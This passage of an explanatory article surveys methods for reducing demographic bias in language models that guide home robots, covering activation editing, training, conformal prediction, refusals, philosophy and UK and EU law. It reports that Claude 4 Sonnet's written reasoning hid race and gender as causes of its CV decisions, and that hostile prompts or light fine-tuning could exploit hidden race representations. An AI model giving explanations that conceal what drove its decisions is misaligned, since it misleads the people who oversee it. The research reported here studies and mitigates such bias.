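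The bias remained about as large after the researchers deleted the praise of diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which was one possible cause. Making GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini reason before answering removed the racial gap in one set of prompts, but the gap returned when the researchers added the 10% limit.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic cue changed, and its written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender. The tested models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at following instructions to ignore demographic information. But such an instruction only adds text to the prompt and doesn't remove the information. A robot maker who tests the instruction on short descriptions of a kitchen could get a different result once the prompt also contains the household's routines, the company's policies and a month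 of notes.

### Editing the model's internal representation

If the model represents a person's group as a pattern in its activations, a program can alter that pattern while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks first averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, scaled to length 1. They did the same for gender. During each decision, the program then replaced the activations v with

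v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. If Black candidates averaged 3 on this line and White candidates averaged 1, every candidate would be moved to 2.

Setting the position to zero badly damaged one family of models, Google's Gemma 3, possibly because these models normally produce values far from zero. Moving everyone to the midpoint worked better. It brought the bias below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1, even though the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

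The method needs access to the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to customers. A robot maker could therefore use the method only on a model it runs itself.

Editing a model's activations can also make it more likely to infer a particular group. Neplenbroek and colleagues took the weights that their probe used to recognise a group, multiplied them by a chosen factor and added them to the activations. When users had stated their group and then talked about things stereotypical of another, the edited models gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations. If the factor was too large, the models produced garbled text consisting only of the group's name.

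When the researchers steered the model towards "no information" for users who had not stated their demographic group, its indirect answers, such as stories about the user, mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. Neplenbroek and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the direction the probe had learned for "no information" reflected introductions that lack a demographic statement, and adding it did not cancel the effect of later talk about miso soup.

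### Removing the shift that a cue causes

In August 2026, Yan and colleagues tested the same idea on cues that never name a group. They measured how much these cues changed a model's activations and its film recommendations, and tried to find out whether the change in activations caused the change in recommendations.

GPT-4o wrote the dialogues. In the cued version, each of the user's turns contained a hint, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang "no cap" or playground games. The neutral version had a bland phrase in the same place, and the chatbot's replies covered the same topics in both.

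To find the layers that mattered, the researchers ran the model on both versions and saved its activations at the last token of the request. They then ran the neutral version again, but at one layer they replaced its activations with those from the cued version. For each layer they calculated

effect = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued),

where D measures how much two runs differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. If the neutral and cued runs differ by 0.20, and the patched run differs from the cued one by only 0.05, the effect is 0.75. Copying that one layer has reproduced three quarters of what the cue did. The researchers left out the 40% of dialogues where the cue had made the least difference, because there was too little to reproduce.

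Next they averaged the difference between cued and neutral activations over many dialogues to get a direction, v, of length 1. During generation, they changed the activations h at the most influential layers to

h′ = h − α(v · h)v,

where α is the strength of the edit. At a strength of 1, the edit exactly deletes whatever lies along v. The researchers went up to 5, and there "removal" is the wrong word. The amount along v becomes 1 − α times what it was, so at 5 it is reversed and four times as large.

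They tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each dialogue now contained two kinds of cue, such as race and gender, and the edit targeted one of them. This gave 18 combinations of model, pair of cues and target. For comparison, they told the model to ignore the targeted characteristic and did not edit its activations.

They measured the results in two ways. The first was how far the plots of the recommended films moved away from those that the targeted cue produced on its own. By this measure, the edit did at least as well as the instruction in 16 of the 18 combinations. The second was the share of recommended films that GPT-4o classified as associated with a racial group, gender or age. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points, for dialogues with race and gender cues. A negative number means fewer such films.

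| Model | Target | Internal edit | Instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Race | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gender | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Race | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender | −0.2 | +1.1 |

The instruction increased the share of associated films in nine of the 18 combinations, although several of those increases were about one point or less. The largest was 5.3 points, for gender on Mistral. This may be partly because an instruction to ignore gender introduces gender into the prompt.

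On Llama, however, the instruction was clearly better for gender and age. It reduced the associated films by 5.4 to 7.6 points, while the edit did not reduce them. Yan and colleagues conclude that the edit often beats the instruction, which is fair for the plots, but when films are counted, which method does better depends on the model.

The comparison also gives the edit an advantage, because the table reports the edit's results at whichever strength worked best, while the instruction was tried only once. At a strength of 1, which only deletes the information, the reduction falls from 16.9 points to 0.9 for Mistral and from 9.2 to 1.9 for Qwen. The largest effects therefore come from pushing the model the other way.

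The researchers edited a random direction by the same amount to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. At a strength of 1, the random edit changed Qwen's recommendations far less than the real edit did in dialogues about race and age (0.015 against 0.079 on their scale). At a strength of 5, the random edit also changed the plots noticeably, so part of the real edit's effect at that strength is general disruption. But the random edit did not reproduce Qwen's drop in films associated with race, which is good evidence that the real edit's direction carries something specific.

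Removing the effect of one cue sometimes changed the effect of another. The edit significantly reduced films associated with the targeted characteristic in seven combinations, but films associated with the other characteristic stayed the same in only three of those. When Yan and colleagues suppressed race in Qwen's dialogues about race and age, the films associated with age fell almost as much as those associated with race. A robot maker therefore couldn't rely on this edit to suppress the effect of Ruth's race while keeping that of her age.

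General ability declined only slightly, with accuracy on 500 MMLU questions falling by at most 0.6 points at a strength of 1 and at most 2.8 points at a strength of 5. The instruction to ignore demographics raised Qwen's accuracy by 10 points, including in elementary mathematics. Yan and colleagues suspect that adding any standing instruction changed the format of Qwen's answers. If so, the format change could also explain some of the instruction's effect on films.

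A more basic problem is that these dialogues can't separate an interest in the topic from an assumption about the user's age. Someone who talks about playground games may just want a film with a playground in it. The age labels are also the least reliable. A human checker agreed with 63% of GPT-4o's labels for age, compared with 83% for gender and 93% for race. Yan and colleagues present the edit as a way to study causes, not as a finished remedy. They add that suppressing the cues to a child's age could remove recommendations that suit or protect the child.

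Editing a model's internal representations can also reveal potential bias that testing its outputs misses. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models matched mortgage applications with names associated with different races. The decisions showed no bias, but the models still represented race internally, and more strongly in later layers. Pushing this representation in one direction changed the decisions, while pushing it in the other had little effect. Hostile prompts and a small amount of extra training could also exploit the representation. A robot that passes every test with its original model could therefore become biased after its maker fine-tunes that model on new data, such as a few thousand household conversations.

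### Training the model to use individual evidence

Unlike the methods described so far, training can make a model better at learning from what Ruth does, as it did for the small model that learned to keep a summary of each user. However, the choice of training examples matters.

Suppose 90 in 100 older people want a quiet robot and 10 want a talkative one. A model that always predicts "quiet" is right 90% of the time, so ordinary training does little to teach it the hints that distinguish the other ten. A trainer could fix this by using equal numbers of both kinds of people. The model then has to use the hints to predict well, but it also learns a false base rate of 50%. After a hint that is four times as likely from someone who wants a talkative robot, it would estimate an 80% chance that the person wants one, when the correct figure is 31%. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying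 the model's odds by the real ones, 1 to 9, but someone has to have measured the real odds first.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to copy the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule. The models had to recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds and learn from the user's choices. The trained models kept improving after the first round, while untrained ones improved little, and the trained models also did better at recommending hotels and products. The simulated users had preferences about things like price but belonged to no group, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would overcome a stereotype.

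A robot should also be able to revise its record of a person. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that stereotypes can shape a robot's first picture of someone, and that confirmation bias and filtering then make that picture hard to correct. A designer who wants efficient, predictable behaviour may make this worse by choosing a simple profile that rarely changes. As a precaution, the robot could store events ("waved the robot away on the stairs, Monday evening") separately from the model's inferences, and delete an inference when the events no longer support it.

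### Asking the person

When the robot isn't sure whether Ruth wants help, it can ask her. The difficulty is deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

In 2023, Ren, Dixit and colleagues described an influential method called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo has a language model list possible next actions and reads off the probability of each, much as Zhang and Soh did. It keeps every action whose probability is above a cutoff. If only one is left, the robot does it, and otherwise it asks for help.

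The cutoff comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The designer collects n example situations in which the right action is known and gives each a score,

s = 1 − p(right action),

so a high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely. To be right 90% of the time, the designer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th. If its value is 0.8, the cutoff is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In a new situation of the same kind, the list of kept actions will include the right one at least 90% of the time, however poor the language model is. A poor model just leads to longer lists and more questions.

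Ren, Dixit and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, and it reached its targets with less human help than the comparison methods. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) built on it in *Introspective Planning*. Their robot first looks up written explanations of why people chose the safe action in similar cases, and then asks fewer unnecessary questions. When Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub's GLOBE is unsure, it consults a language model instead of the resident.

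If the cutoff is 0.2 and the robot's prior that Ruth wants her basket carried is 0.7, "carry it" (0.7) and "leave it" (0.3) both stay on the list, so the robot asks her. If two or three of the robot's own notes raise the estimate to 0.9, "leave it" falls to 0.1 and drops off the list, and the robot takes the basket without asking. A stronger stereotype therefore makes the robot less likely to ask the question that would correct it.

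The 90% guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it is an average over everyone. Suppose that nine in ten residents fit the model's assumptions, and the list includes the right action for them 97% of the time. For the tenth resident, it does so only 27% of the time. The average is still 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the examples. If the designer collected the examples from students in a laboratory, the guarantee doesn't cover Ruth.

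A designer can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, which restores the guarantee within each one. But the robot then has to know the person's group, and it will ask more questions of people in groups that the model predicts badly. Even then, someone who is unusual for their group gets no individual guarantee. If 95% of people over 80 want help with laundry, a perfectly calibrated robot will assign a 95% probability to Ruth wanting help and will not ask her.

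A robot could help limit stereotyped predictions by asking every new user a few low-stakes questions on the first day, even when it is sure of its predictions. It would then find out early which users don't fit them.

### Forbidding some predictions

Some predictions may be so harmful when wrong, or rest on so little evidence, that the robot shouldn't make them. Model developers already train models to refuse questions such as which of two people looks more intelligent. Refusals are no longer limited to commercial models. Hirota and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, refused 41% to 86% of such questions, depending on the question set.

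Even when a model refuses the question, a photograph can still influence its other answers, as the stories about mechanics and nurses showed. How far this influence extends is less certain. In another of Hirota and colleagues' tests, the user attached a photograph and asked for an explanation of a term such as linear algebra. A second language model judged whether men or women had received the more technical version. On a scale from 0 to 100, InternVL3-14B scored 14.4, which means that one gender's explanation was judged more technical about 64% of the time instead of 50%. GPT-5 scored 3.6. With about 100 comparisons per term, an unbiased model would score around 4 by chance, so GPT-5's result is no evidence of bias in this task. Hirota and colleagues conclude that all 20 models use the photograph when they shouldn't, but the stories support that better than the explanations do.

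A robot's designer can go further than refusal by writing software that never requests the prediction. A delivery robot needs to know whether someone is about to step in front of it, and it can estimate that from their speed and direction without asking a language model how dangerous they are. In their audit of robot prompts, Hundt and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe everywhere, its maker could instead test it for one limited setting. They also favour a rule that keeps a robot that fails a safety test out of use until its maker has fixed the cause.

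A ban has drawbacks as well. If a robot may not estimate whether Ruth is confused, it can't call her daughter when she puts a plastic kettle on the gas ring. The designer could allow the robot to react to the kettle without drawing any conclusion about her mind.

### The dispute over accurate group information

Suppose all these methods work, and the robot's prior accurately reflects that 12% of group A and 10% of group B step into its path in the hospital corridor. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong for the robot to treat the two groups differently on that basis.

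In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. First, the observer must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their own life, when it is relevant and reasonably available. Second, if the judgment is about the person's choices, it must not belittle their ability to choose for themselves.

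On this account, if Ruth has twice refused help and a robot still assumes she will accept it because most women her age do, the robot fails the first condition even if the statistic is right. Eidelson does allow the use of group statistics. A robot that combines an accurate base rate with everything it can reasonably learn about Ruth could meet both conditions.

Rima Basu goes further in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), arguing that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the evidence supports it and the believer never acts on it. It is unclear how this applies to a robot, which may have no beliefs in the relevant sense, although its designers do decide what it should assume about people.

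Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's argument in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020) is easier to apply to a machine. She distinguishes having high confidence in something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. Acceptance requires more evidence when a mistake would be morally worse. Being taken for a waiter or a thief because of one's race is a serious harm, partly because so many people make the same mistake about the same person. Group statistics are therefore not enough for acceptance, even when they justify some confidence.

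Philosophers call this kind of view moral encroachment. Critics reply that moral stakes give us reason to act carefully but not to change what we believe. For a planner, the two positions can lead to the same behaviour. The robot keeps its estimate of 12%, and the designer makes the planner penalise false alarms more heavily, so that the robot needs stronger evidence before it treats anyone as a hazard.

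Tamar Szabó Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) points out that ignoring group information has drawbacks too. In a society where race affects people's jobs and incomes, someone who ignores race neglects base rates that carry real information. Someone who takes in that information also takes in the associations that come with it, and has to spend effort controlling them. Gendler argues that both options have drawbacks as long as the society stays as it is, but she doesn't conclude that people should act on the base rates.

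One of her examples is the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black. In 1995, he was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman gave him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. She may have been right that most of the Black men in the building worked there. But the attendants all wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. She could see evidence that he was not an attendant, so the base rate did not excuse her mistake. Katherine Puddifoot argues more generally in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017) that stereotypes also distort how people interpret and remember evidence, so avoiding them can make judgments more accurate.

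When a robot has no information about the individual, ignoring the group can be dangerous. Suppose a robot hears a thud in another room and should check on the person if the chance of a bad fall is above 5%. The chance is 8% for its older users and 1% for its younger ones. If two in seven of its users are old, a robot that ignores age will estimate 3% for everyone and check on nobody, including the older users it should check on.

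Most people would also want a robot to explain an electric socket differently to a four-year-old and an electrician. Ambilduke and colleagues regard adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only when someone explicitly asks for it. They included children in their test of requested adaptation because children's understanding develops with age. They did not define a style for elderly people because that would have meant assuming something about their mental abilities. Their rule is sensible for a chatbot's tone, but a robot should keep scissors away from a four-year-old without being asked.

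The distinction is often clearer with disability. If a man tells the robot that he is blind, the robot has information about him personally. That is a fairly direct reason to read labels aloud to him, but not to refuse to let him carry a box. The robot could also avoid guessing by offering everybody the same options, such as louder speech or larger text.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Eidelson accepts statistics as part of the evidence and Gendler doesn't recommend acting on them alone. They differ most when statistics are the robot's only evidence and its action would burden the person. Checking on someone after a thud mainly benefits that person, who can send the robot away, while following a visitor around a shop because of his race burdens him for the benefit of others. A robot can usually look again, wait or ask, which makes it harder to argue that the statistic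 was the only evidence it could have used.

### Direct discrimination in British law

British law is stricter than some of the philosophers. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, disability or age. The Act applies to employers, landlords and service providers, among others, so it covers a hospital that runs delivery robots but generally not a householder whose robot is rude to a guest.

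An accurate statistic is no defence for treating people differently by race. The leading case concerned British immigration officers at Prague Airport, who in 2001 questioned Roma travellers more sceptically than other Czechs because more Roma went on to claim asylum. In 2004, the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled this direct discrimination. Lady Hale accepted that assumptions about a group may often be true, but said the law aims to have each person treated as an individual.

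The rules differ by characteristic. An organisation may treat people differently because of age if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, so a hospital might be able to justify checking on older patients more often. The Act allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others, and requires organisations to make reasonable adjustments for them. An operator whose robot had to ignore disability completely could breach that duty.

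Hiding the label doesn't necessarily end the legal problem. If a robot treats speakers of a dialect worse, and most of them belong to one ethnic group, this may be indirect discrimination, which the operator would have to justify.

Hundt and colleagues describe their models' answers as consistent with direct discrimination. This careful wording is right, because a model that gives "low trust" to a mute person in a test has not yet treated anyone less favourably. If an employer's robot acted on that answer, the employer might be treating that person less favourably.

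### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. It also applies to makers outside the EU who sell there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Three of the practices that Article 5 bans are relevant to models that predict human behaviour, and all three bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The first ban covers AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason given in the Act's preamble is scientific doubt about reading emotions from faces and other physical signs. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover inferring someone's mood from written messages. The ban doesn't stop Ruth's robot from reading her mood from her face at home. But if a paid carer comes every morning,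 the home is also a workplace, and the robot might break the rule by reading the carer's mood the same way.

Another ban covers predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A security robot that predicted theft from a visitor's nationality alone would be close to what the ban describes, but a robot that gave a fellow worker "low trust" would not, because the ban is about criminal offences.

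The Act also prohibits using biometric data to work out a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. Age and sex are not on the list, so a camera program may still guess that Ruth is old. A company that breaks any of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the amendment added further prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October.

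Systems that recognise emotions outside the banned settings count as high-risk. The requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. In December 2026, a company selling a home robot that reads faces has to obey the bans and tell people that the robot is reading their emotions, but most of the detailed requirements won't apply for another year or more.

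The amendment also addresses the problem that a company can't test for bias against groups it has no record of. A new Article 4a, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, but only with safeguards and when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In EU law, sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion and health, but not age or sex. So a company doesn't need this exception to check whether its robot misjudges 81-year-olds, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.
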